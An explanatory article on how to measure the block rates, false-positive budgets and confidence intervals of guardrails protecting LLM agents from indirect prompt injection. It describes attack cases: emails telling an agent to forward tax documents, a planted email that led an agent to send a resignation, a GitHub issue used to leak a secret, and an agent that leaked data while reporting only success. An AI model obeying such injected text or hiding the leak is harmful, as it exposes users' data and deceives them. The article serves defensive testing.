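# Measuring block rates, mitigation delay and overhead of guardrails for LLM agents, with confidence intervals

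## Agents, indirect injections and what a guardrail test counts

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are software functions that, for example, search a mailbox, open a file, query a database or send a message. The model proposes a call, and the surrounding program executes it. The returned text, called the tool output, is added to the agent's context, which is the running text the model uses to produce its next step. An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task.

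Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in content the agent reads, rather than in the user's request, so that the agent will act on it. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's model that can flag, block or stop what the agent reads or does. The companies that sell guardrails and the researchers who publish them tend to summarize performance as a single percentage, which depends heavily on what the tester counted.

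### One attack from start to finish

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a hypothetical attack. A user asks an agent to summarise unread emails. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls.

The agent first calls its email tool. The tool returns the unread messages as text, including the attacker's, and the program adds that text to the context. This is the exposure, the moment when the agent can first read the injected text. The model must now choose its next step from a single stream of text that contains the system's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's sentence. Shaw (2026) points out in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* that nothing in the architecture separates them.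 Suppose the model treats the attacker's sentence as a legitimate order and proposes a search of the user's files for tax documents. This is the onset, the agent's first step that serves the attacker's goal. The model then proposes an email to the attacker's address with the documents attached, and the program sends it. Afterwards, the agent writes the summary that the user asked for.

A user may not notice a successful injection. When Shaw tested an undefended frontier model, one attack succeeded, and the agent leaked the data but told the user only that the ordinary task was complete. The injected instruction can also be invisible. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, an October 2026 news report in Infosecurity Magazine, describes real phishing emails that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails contained a lure for the human recipient and hidden text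 for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Attackers often hide such text with HTML comments, invisible styling or zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

The harm also does not have to resemble the user's task. In a demonstration by OpenAI, an automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user then asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

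### Where a guardrail can act

The earliest useful place for a check is between the tool and the agent's context. If the guardrail removes the attacker's email there, the agent never reads the instruction in it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluates fifteen detectors for this position, most of them small classifiers that score a piece of text for signs of injection. When a detector flags a tool output, the deployment either drops the output or stops the task and asks a human. The detector must judge the text alone, before the agent has done anything, and harmless text can score high. The detector PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's confirmation message, "Password updated."

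A guardrail can also check a tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs. By then the agent has read and followed the injection, but nothing outside the agent has changed. The guardrail also has much better evidence at this point, because it can compare the proposed call, such as an email sending tax documents to an unknown address, with the user's request for a summary. Shaw calls this boundary the chokepoint, because a check there can block an action whatever led the model to propose it. But blocking the call leaves the injected text in the context, so the agent may try another route at its next step.

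Developers who use Amazon's managed agent service cannot evaluate the model's decision to call a tool before the call runs, as Matsuzaki explains in *Securing AI agents*, an undated post from Datadog. Datadog is a monitoring company that sells its own guardrail.

After the program executes an action, what a guardrail can still prevent depends on the action. Once the email with the tax documents has left, a flag can only end the session, warn the user and perhaps prevent a second email. If the action was only a step towards the harm, the guardrail may still be able to prevent the harm. In a case Matsuzaki staged, a user asks for a summary of a GitHub issue (a public bug report), and text in the issue tells the agent to fetch a secret and include it in its reply. After the agent has fetched the secret, a check on the tool output or the final answer can still prevent the leak.

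In that demonstration, the guardrail correctly passed the user's innocent request as safe. A filter on user prompts therefore doesn't protect against an indirect injection. The guardrail then flagged the issue text, the call for the secret, the result of that call and the final answer. The secret still leaked because Matsuzaki had turned blocking off to observe the whole attack. A tester who counted flags would have recorded a detection at every stage of the attack, even though it succeeded.

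### Four rates from one table

Suppose a tester runs 100 attack episodes, each with one injected tool output, and 100 ordinary tasks with four tool outputs each. The guardrail screens tool outputs while the agent keeps working, so a slow verdict can arrive too late. All the counts are invented.

| Invented counts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack episodes that the guardrail stopped in time | 60 | 0 | 60 |
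| Attack episodes in which the attacker reached the goal | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Attack episodes in which the agent ignored the injection | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Benign tool outputs | 12 | 388 | 400 |

The **detection rate** is the share of injected items that the guardrail flags, whether or not the flag prevents harm. Here it is 70 out of 100, or 70%. The **block rate** is the share of attack episodes in which the guardrail stops the attack before its harmful action takes effect. Here it is 60%. In the other ten flagged episodes, the flag came after the email had been sent.

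The **attack success rate** is the share of attack episodes in which the attacker's goal is achieved, here 22%. It does not add up to 100% with the block rate, because in 18 episodes the guardrail let the injection through and the agent read it but carried on with its task. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% would therefore give a block rate of 78% for a guardrail that stopped 60% of attacks. The error can be far larger. Shaw ran a small open model, llama3.1:8b, with no guardrail. The model reached the injected content in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none, so the same subtraction would give a block rate of 100% even though there was no guardrail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model into forbidden output), avoids this confusion by reporting the attack success rate alongside a "pass guardrail rate",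 the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through as safe.

Even the count of successful attacks can be wrong, because an agent may have good reasons to use the tool that the attacker wants it to use. The tester therefore has to check what the call contained. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways and got an attack success rate of 21.7% when counting every run in which the attacker's target tool appeared in the log, but 1.2% when checking the arguments of the calls.

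The block rate is the same whether the guardrail drops only the poisoned email and lets the agent summarise the rest, or ends the whole session. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) therefore also reports utility under attack, which measures how well the agent completes the user's task during an attack.

The **false-positive rate** is the share of benign items that the guardrail flags. Readers can interpret it only if the tester states what counts as an item, such as a tool output or a whole task. In the invented example, the guardrail flags 12 of 400 benign tool outputs, or 3%. If those 12 outputs are spread across ten of the 100 ordinary tasks, and one flag stops a task, the guardrail disrupts 10% of the tasks. Liu measured both rates on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the benign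 tool outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

### The guardrail that blocks everything

A guardrail could consist of one line of code that flags every item. On the attack episodes in the table, it would have a detection rate of 100%, a block rate of 100% because it runs quickly, and an attack success rate of zero. No product could beat those figures. But the guardrail would also flag all 400 benign tool outputs, so no user would ever get a summary.

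A guardrail that flags half of all items at random would detect about half of the injections. A detection rate is therefore evidence of skill only to the extent that it exceeds the false-positive rate on comparable benign items. If a report gives only a block rate, readers can't tell whether the guardrail is excellent or simply blocks every item.

JasperLS, a 2023 detector, comes close to this guardrail. Liu ran it at its default threshold (the score above which a detector flags an item) on 7,504 passages of ordinary text from software documentation, business email and educational web pages, and it flagged 99.9% of them. On AgentDojo it would have stopped 97.9% of benign tasks. With the threshold set so that it flagged only 1% of benign tool outputs, it caught 23.4% of the injected ones, so it can tell the two apart only weakly. A fair comparison of guardrails therefore has to fix the false-positive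 rate before measuring how many attacks each one catches.

### What a 95% confidence interval means

In Shaw's test, one of 43 attacks succeeded against the undefended frontier model, a rate of 2.3% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 12.1%). None succeeded when a guardrail exposed only the tools needed for the user's request (95% confidence interval 0% to 8.2%). With so few attacks, the test cannot show whether the guardrail made a difference, and Shaw declines to name a best guardrail.

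A confidence interval is a range that a tester computes from the data by a fixed procedure, and the 95% describes that procedure. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, with new attacks drawn in the same way, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.4% and 12.1%. That particular interval either contains the true rate or it doesn't. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the error to confusing what holds before anyone has seen the data with what holds afterwards. A more modest reading, which follows Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, is that rates inside the interval are more compatible with the observed counts than rates outside it, provided the calculation's assumptions are right.

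Two other misreadings matter for guardrails. One is to treat the interval as a forecast of the next test. According to Greenland and colleagues, the estimate from a second, equally precise study has an 83% chance of falling inside the first study's interval under ideal conditions. The other is to conclude that two guardrails perform alike because their intervals overlap. Comparing them requires an interval for the difference between them. Experience seems to offer little protection against such mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about an interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and the more experienced did no better.

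The interval also covers only sampling error, not flaws in the test itself. Shaw audited an earlier test that had reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for llama3.1:8b. With 43 attacks, that rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 76%. The corrected rate was zero, because 39 of the 43 injections had never reached the agent and the scoring had counted ordinary tool use as compromise. An interval from a fixed set of benchmark attacks doesn't account for an attacker who studies the guardrail and writes attacks to evade it, which is why Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds.

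### How many, how soon, at what cost

A guardrail test has to measure how many attacks the guardrail stops, how soon it stops them, and how much it affects ordinary work through failed tasks, delays and added expense. Wang and colleagues similarly evaluate jailbreak guardrails on security, efficiency and utility, but they do not measure how long an attack runs before the guardrail stops it. This matters little for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, but an agent keeps acting, and in ten seconds it may go from searching for tax documents to sending them.

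The answers are not independent, because they all depend on the threshold, the score at which the guardrail flags an item. Lowering the threshold makes the guardrail flag more injections. It may also flag them sooner, since a faint hint in the email can be enough where it previously took a suspicious tool call. But the guardrail also flags more benign items, and each of these flags can stop a user's task or take up a reviewer's time. In Liu's test on a mix of benign and injected AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard at its default threshold caught nearly three-quarters of the injections and flagged 20% of the benign outputs. With the threshold raised to hold false positives to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the injections.

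A guardrail can raise more false alarms without stopping more attacks. When Shaw added a second language model to judge each proposed call, the share of benign tasks that failed rose from 7.7% to 11.5%, and the one attack that had succeeded before still did. The rise is only two tasks out of 52, so it is weak evidence of harm.

The placement and speed of checks both affect block rate, mitigation delay and overhead. Each check in Matsuzaki's demonstration took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the six checks on one short request took more than ten seconds in total. Removing the check on tool outputs would save some of that time, but the first chance to stop the attack would then come when the agent proposes a harmful call. Running the checks alongside the agent would spare the user most of the wait, but more flags would arrive after the agent has sent the email.

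## Building the attack and benign test sets

A tester needs attack episodes to measure how many attacks a guardrail stops, and benign episodes to measure how often it interrupts ordinary work. Building them takes five steps: choosing the tasks, collecting benign tool outputs, inserting injections, labelling the results, and separating the data that sets the threshold from the data that measures performance. A mistake at any step distorts the measured rates.

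### Choosing the tasks

Ideally, the test tasks are those of the agent that the guardrail will protect, but most published tests start from public benchmarks built for different purposes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates whole environments in which an agent carries out tasks with working tools. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) usually simulates only a single tool response that contains an injection. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, which tests models on documents with inserted instructions and involves no tools. Two other datasets contain no attacks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customers who ask an agent to change orders and flights, and *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless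 sentences that look suspicious.

| Benchmark | Contents | What a tester can measure with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, combined into 629 attack cases | Blocked attacks, false positives and completed user tasks over whole episodes |
| InjecAgent | 17 user requests × 62 attacker instructions = 1,054 cases | Whether an agent follows an injection in its next one or two steps |
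| BIPIA | 125 test instructions inserted into 400 documents, giving 86,250 prompts | Detection in emails, web pages, news articles, tables and code |
| τ-bench | 115 retail and 50 airline tasks | False positives during customer-service work |
| NotInject | 339 sentences | False positives on words that are common in attacks |

AgentDojo comes closest to a real episode. Each user task includes the sequence of tool calls that solves it, and each attacker goal includes code that inspects the environment afterwards, for example to see whether money has been transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred code to a language-model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The benchmark has grown since its first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal,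 so testers should state which version they used.

In InjecAgent, the tester assumes that the agent has already made the right first tool call, gives it the poisoned response and checks what it does next. In data-theft attacks, GPT-4 simulates the result of the theft, and the tester checks whether the agent then sends the data to the attacker. This method takes few resources, but it can't show how long an attack runs or whether the agent still finishes the user's task. BIPIA is less like a test of an agent because its attacks succeed through what the model writes, so it can test a guardrail that reads text but not one that judges actions.

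The agents in τ-bench cancel orders and issue refunds, so the benchmark is useful for checking whether a guardrail flags legitimate actions. But agents fail some benign tasks even without a guardrail. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, gpt-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. A tester therefore has to record which actions the guardrail flags, rather than count every failed task as a false positive.

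### Collecting benign outputs by clean replay

A false-positive rate is meaningful only if the items used to measure it are benign. Liu ensures this with clean replay. Without using a language model, a program executes the tool calls that a benchmark lists as the correct solution to a task. It runs them in an environment without injections and records each output exactly as the agent would receive it. For a request to summarise unread emails, the program calls the email tool and stores the messages it returns. The simulated mailbox contains no attacks, so the output is benign by construction and needs no human label.

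AgentDojo's 97 tasks yielded 339 outputs. Liu replayed 675 τ-bench tasks, many more than the 165 in the original paper, and obtained 1,533 outputs.

Clean replay covers only the ideal path through a task. A live agent also searches for the wrong name, opens an irrelevant file or gets an error message, and a guardrail may flag any of the resulting outputs. This limitation is more serious for a guardrail that judges actions, because the replayed calls are all correct and an agent's clumsier calls probably cause more false alarms. The replayed calls can serve as benign actions, but such a guardrail also needs to be tested on live episodes of clean tasks.

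Real tool outputs are also messier than simulated ones, as Liu acknowledges. A team can add recordings of its own agent's work to the benign set, but these may contain real attacks, for example in an email the agent read. Someone therefore has to read the flagged recordings before counting them as false positives.

Some of the benign items should look suspicious. To build NotInject, Li and Liu compared word frequencies in attack and benign datasets and looked for words, such as "ignore", that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three human evaluators screened the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, 113 sentences for each number, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The four open-source detectors they tested flagged more than 40% of the sentences. Detectors can also flag more sentences as the number of suspicious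 words rises. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a guard model, flagged about 2% of the sentences with one such word and 11% of those with three.

A good score on NotInject does not guarantee few false positives on tool outputs. Li and Liu trained their own detector to avoid this bias towards single words and reported state-of-the-art results on NotInject. Liu later found that this detector gives the same scores as PIGuard, which flagged many of AgentDojo's benign outputs.

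Tool outputs can also contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as the steps for completing a form. A guardrail that flags every instruction will wrongly flag these. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks.

### Inserting the injections

An injection belongs where an outsider could plausibly write. AgentDojo has placeholders in places such as email bodies and file contents. In one InjecAgent case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the injection goes into the text of a review, not the reviewer's name or rating. τ-bench has no such places, so Liu added one in the product names of the shop's catalogue, because a marketplace seller would write them. Liu notes that another choice, such as product reviews, might have favoured different detectors. In tests on four models, Yi and colleagues found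 that injected instructions succeeded more often at the end of a document than at the beginning or in the middle.

The agent must also read the injection, which rarely happened in the earlier test that Shaw audited. AgentDojo's lists of correct tool calls help ensure this, because the tester can use them to put the injection in data the agent must retrieve for the task.

The attacker's goal must be achievable too. Zhan and colleagues found that about 30% of the attacker instructions written by GPT-4 lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale, and they added the missing details. Without them, these attacks would have failed even against an agent that tried to carry them out, and a tester would have mistaken the failures for resistance. AgentDojo checks achievability more directly by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request and seeing whether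 it can complete it.

Attack and benign items should differ only in whether they contain an attack. If every injected item were an email and every benign item a web page, a guardrail could score well by telling emails from web pages. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, therefore draws its benign and malicious texts from the same four categories, which include user comments and image captions. Of its 991 malicious texts, 390 contain no explicit instruction, and the detectors tested largely missed attacks of this kind. A test set with only explicit instructions would have hidden that weakness.

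### Labelling the results by differential replay

Once the injections are in place, the tester has to identify which tool outputs contain them. Liu first searched each output for the injected text, but this failed because AgentDojo converts its tool outputs to YAML, a text format for structured data. The conversion moves line breaks and adds escape characters, so an injection of several lines no longer matches the original string. For one attack template, the search labelled every injected output as benign, so a detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to produce false positives.

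Differential replay avoids the search. The program runs the correct tool calls in both the clean environment and the one with the injection, then compares the two outputs of each call. An output counts as injected if the two differ and as benign if they are identical. In the email example, the list of messages changes when one message contains an injection, regardless of how the program wraps its lines. The user's calendar stays the same, so a calendar output from the same episode is still benign.

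Liu applied three attack templates to 339 clean outputs from AgentDojo. Each template changed 144 outputs and left 195 unchanged, for a total of 432 injected and 585 benign outputs. The 585 benign outputs are therefore in effect the same 195 outputs counted three times.

The comparison works only if a tool returns the same text each time. An output that includes the current time, a random identifier or a live web page will differ between runs even without an injection, so the tester has to freeze such values first. A difference also doesn't prove that the output contains the whole injected instruction, because a tool may truncate long text. Reading a sample of the outputs labelled as injected would reveal both problems.

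To test a guardrail that judges actions, the tester also needs to know which proposed calls serve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo lists the calls that would carry out each goal, so the tester can produce a first set of labels by comparing the agent's calls and their arguments with that list. Someone should then review the calls that don't match, because an agent may achieve the goal in another way.

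### Keeping training, calibration and test data apart

The tester should choose thresholds on separate calibration data and keep the test data for the final measurement, because a threshold chosen on the test data will partly fit chance patterns in that data. Liu chose each detector's 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used to evaluate it, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. The tester should split the data by task rather than by individual output, because two outputs from one task may contain the same emails or records.

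Attacks also need to be split into training and test sets if anyone uses them to train or tune a guardrail. Yi and colleagues split BIPIA's attacks by type, with 25 types for training and 25 others for testing, so that the test set contains only types of attack absent from training.

The tester controls these divisions but not the guardrail's training data, which few developers publish. PIGuard's developers did, and Liu searched the data for the opening characters of the benchmarks' attacks, ignoring spacing and capital letters. It contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and code answers, with and without attacks). These included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails.

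PIGuard's training data contained none of the attacks from BIPIA's test half, so its developers had followed the usual rules. But the attacks in both halves came from the same generator, and testers insert them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard's high score on the test half is therefore weak evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar inputs. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai relied on BIPIA's email and table tasks when it concluded in a 2025 comparison that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

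PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not inside tool responses. Liu inserted all 62 into τ-bench tool outputs. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with other attacks. Training on an attack's wording gave PIGuard no visible advantage when the surrounding text was new. Only nine attacks were absent from the training data, so the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit.

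A detector's performance seems to depend more on the form of its training inputs than on the attack strings in them. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on tool outputs with planted instructions led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training sources and the benchmarks. A team choosing a guardrail should therefore check the form of its training inputs as well as whether they included the test attacks. Liu's search finds only exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

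### Many attacks, few techniques

A large test set can contain few distinct attack ideas. BIPIA's 86,250 test prompts all come from 125 instructions. The repetition is harder to see when automated tools generate the attacks, because each attack may have new wording.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 combinations of user task and attacker goal. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection to resist injections, and tested both copies with three unseen attack methods. The most effective of these methods succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

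The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, which varied the model and the training method. This evidence is weaker than it seems because each rate comes from only 40 cases. The main result is 19 successful attacks against 11, and in the other three settings the difference was one or two cases. The study supports the claim that the number of attacks is a poor guide to their value more strongly than the claim that more attacks make a defence worse.

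The researchers attribute this to repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it keeps earning its reward by reusing the technique across tasks. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer satisfied it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure techniques instead, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each attack redirects the agent, then reduced the descriptions to recurring techniques. A second grading step scored how well those techniques explained unseen attacks. As the collections grew, RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, while PISmith's stagnated or fell. Help Net Security's November 2026 news report *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* notes that the researchers have not checked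 the grader against human judgement and do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

The experiment was about training, but repetition also weakens a test. Thousands of rewordings of one technique mostly show how a guardrail handles that technique, so they provide less statistical information than the same number of independent attacks. A tester should therefore sort the attacks by technique and report how many techniques the set contains. When the budget is limited, an attack that works in a new way is more useful than another rewording.

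### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can adapt to the guardrail, but even a varied set of test attacks is fixed once written. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a specific attack without being robust. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that many defences that first seemed effective later turned out to have limited robustness.

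An attacker can adapt by learning how the defence works, or by trying an attack and revising it based on the result. He et al. tested the second approach against models they had hardened with their own method. Ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models. Attackers that revised their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases on the three models tested this way.

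The two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers picked those 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected model. However, the attackers used a model with only four billion parameters, so a better-funded attacker might succeed more often.

A block rate measured on fixed attacks is an upper bound on the block rate against an adaptive attacker, who can choose the attack in the set that works best on each task and also write new ones. If a guardrail stops four out of five injections in every task, its block rate is 80%, but an attacker who can try all five will get one past it every time. AgentDojo's scoring can account for this by counting a case as a successful attack if any attack in a collection succeeds.

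The bound applies to attackers with the skill and patience to adapt. A guardrail may exceed its measured block rate against attacks cruder than those in the test. The false-positive rate on benign work does not depend on the attacker.

### An invented test of two guardrails

A hypothetical comparison of two guardrails shows how the steps fit together. Guardrail A classifies each tool output before it enters the agent's context. Guardrail B judges each of the agent's proposed actions before it runs. *StepGuard* describes tests on AgentDojo with a guard model that, like B, judges actions before they run.

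| Invented test data | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attack episodes | 300 (60 tasks with 5 injections each) | Measuring how many attacks each guardrail stops, and how soon |
| Benign calibration tasks | 1,000 | Setting the thresholds of A and B |
| Benign test tasks | 1,000 | Measuring false positives and overhead |

The calibration and test data share no benign tasks. The tester counts whole benign tasks because A screens tool outputs and B screens actions, so counts of flagged items would not be comparable. The agent runs live in every episode because B can judge only what the agent proposes. Differential replay still supplies the labels for the tool outputs that A screens.

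A and B are tested on the same 300 combinations of task and injection, so neither has an easier set of attacks. The five injections in each task use different techniques, but they share the user's request, the tools and the surrounding data, so a guardrail that stops one is more likely to stop the others.

A real team would struggle to find the example's 2,000 benign tasks in public benchmarks. AgentDojo's 97 tasks and the 675 that Liu replayed from τ-bench total only 772. Most of the rest would have to come from the team's own agent, and someone would first have to check them for real attacks.

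## Setting an equal false-positive budget

A tester could make guardrail A or B appear to stop more attacks just by lowering its threshold. To prevent this, the tester sets a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate allowed, and adjusts both thresholds to meet it before measuring any block rate.

### How much the threshold matters

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured how lowering the false-positive rate affects detection by the first version of PromptGuard, Meta's injection detector. On about 24,000 prompts with and without injections, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the injections and flagged 2.9% of the benign prompts at its default threshold of 0.5. Reducing false positives to 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which lowered detection to 12.8%. Meta's own evaluation had reported 71% detection at the same 1% rate, on different data. Meta has since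 released Prompt Guard 2, so these figures are out of date, but they show that one detector can have very different detection rates on the same data depending on the threshold, and that a vendor can choose to quote the higher one.

The choice of budget can change which detector catches more injections. At a 1% false-positive rate, InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained, caught 20.4% of the injections and PromptGuard caught 12.8%. At 0.1%, PromptGuard caught more, 9.4% against InjecGuard's 6.6%. At 0.05%, InjecGuard was ahead again. A tester who sets the budget after seeing such results can choose the winner, so the budget should be written down before the test starts.

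Some reports avoid choosing a false-positive budget by giving the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. AUC covers all thresholds, including many that no one would use because they flag a large share of ordinary work. PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but caught far fewer injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

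### A budget per task

A budget of 1% per tool output sounds strict, but an agent reads many outputs in one task. If a guardrail flags each benign output with probability p, independently of the others, it flags at least one of n outputs with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a false-positive rate of p = 1% per output and 12 outputs per task, the guardrail would interrupt 11.4% of benign tasks, or about one in nine, assuming false alarms are independent. Limiting interruptions to 1% of benign tasks would require a rate of about 0.08% per output, or one false alarm in roughly 1,200 outputs.

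In practice, flags within a task are not independent, because the task's outputs often resemble each other. AgentDojo's benign tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. The formula predicts that PIGuard, given its false-positive rate per output, would interrupt about 70% of these tasks, but Liu measured about 60%. Part of the gap arises because some tasks have many more outputs than others. The formula gives only a rough estimate, so the tester should count interrupted tasks directly.

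Counting tasks also makes A and B comparable, because a task may contain many more tool outputs than actions. If an agent reads 12 outputs and takes five actions, a budget of 1% per item would let A interrupt 11.4% of tasks and B only 4.9%. Being allowed more false positives would raise A's block rate. A budget per task removes this advantage by counting a benign task as one false positive if the guardrail flags anything in it. *DreamGuard* (2026), which introduces a guardrail that checks actions before they run, defines its false-positive rate this way.

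Counting false positives by task has two weaknesses. Long tasks give a guardrail more chances to raise a false alarm, so a threshold that meets the budget on short tasks may exceed it on long ones. The benign test tasks should therefore have about the same mix of lengths as the agent's real work. A task with one flag also counts the same as a task with six. If the deployment drops flagged outputs and lets the agent continue, six missing outputs do more damage than one, so the tester should also report the number of flags per task.

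### Why rare attacks call for a low budget

A false-positive rate of 1% may be too high, because most of an agent's tasks contain no attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent carries out 100,000 tasks and one in 1,000 contains an injection. A guardrail flags 80% of the attack tasks and 1% of the benign ones.

| Invented counts | Tasks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 100 | 80 |
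| Benign | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,079 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms (7.4%) are real. A reviewer would have to check about 12 false alarms for each attack and might soon stop looking carefully. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of real alarms to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 44%.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are, and test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, reports that about 60% of its best monitor's alerts were correct. In that test, 8.1% of the runs were rogue, and the monitor caught 95.4% of them and flagged 5.6% of the others. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates.

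A false-positive rate is the share of benign tasks that trigger an alarm, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate, but the figure is a share of alarms. The same monitor with the same threshold would produce a different percentage on a test set with more attacks. The study also found that false and true alarms often had similar scores, so a reviewer can't save much work by starting with the highest-scoring alarms.

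The right budget is hard to calculate because no one knows in advance how many of an agent's tasks will contain attacks. A team can instead start from the number of false alarms it can tolerate. With 1,000 tasks a day, a budget of 1% of benign tasks allows about ten false alarms a day. The invented comparison of A and B uses this 1% budget.

### From scores to a threshold

The tester first runs the agent on the 1,000 invented calibration tasks while each guardrail records its scores but blocks nothing. If a guardrail could block, its first flag might end the task and the tester would never see the later scores.

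Each task then gets a single number, the highest score that the guardrail gave to anything in it. If guardrail A gives the outputs of task i the scores sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂ and so on, the task's score is

Mᵢ = max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …).

The guardrail interrupts a task exactly when Mᵢ, the task's highest score, exceeds the threshold. The threshold for a budget α is therefore the (1 − α) quantile of the task scores, the value that a share α of them exceeds. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) uses the same rule for single prompts. With 1,000 tasks and a 1% budget, the tester sorts the task scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the eleventh, so that ten tasks score above it. The tester does the same for B. The two thresholds may be very different, such as 0.97 and 0.4, because the guardrails use their scales differently.

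The tester now freezes both thresholds and runs the guardrails on the 1,000 benign test tasks. Only this second run gives a realised false-positive rate, because each threshold was set so that ten calibration tasks would exceed it. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data and later acknowledged that they should have used separate validation data. If the realised rate misses the budget, the tester should report it and not adjust the threshold to fit the test tasks. An adjusted threshold would need new test tasks.

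The quantile rule targets the budget but doesn't guarantee that the true false-positive rate stays within it. With 1,000 calibration tasks and a threshold that ten of them exceed, the probability that the true rate is above 1% is about 58%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrated the problem in a simulation and proposed a stricter rule. The tester chooses the threshold so that the probability of the true rate exceeding the budget is at most a set level, such as 5%. For a 1% budget and 1,000 calibration tasks, no more than four tasks may then score above the threshold.

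In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied a rule of this kind to an agent monitor that watches for tasks going wrong rather than for injections, but also has a false-alarm budget per task. They started with the highest threshold and lowered it step by step, each time using an exact binomial test on separate successful runs to check whether the data ruled out a false-alarm rate above the budget. They stopped at the first threshold that failed the test and kept the one before it. With a budget of 10%, the realised false-alarm rate was 6.6%.

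The guarantee requires a higher threshold, which leaves part of the budget unused and misses more. A team that promises its users an interruption rate of no more than 1% needs this stricter rule. The simpler rule is enough for comparing two guardrails, provided the tester applies it to both. Testing at two budgets also shows whether the gap between guardrails depends on the budget. At a budget of 10%, Kumar and colleagues' monitor caught 41% of failures, against 34% for a simpler baseline. At 20%, it caught 56% against 38%, so its advantage grew from 7 to 18 percentage points.

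### Tied scores and yes-or-no products

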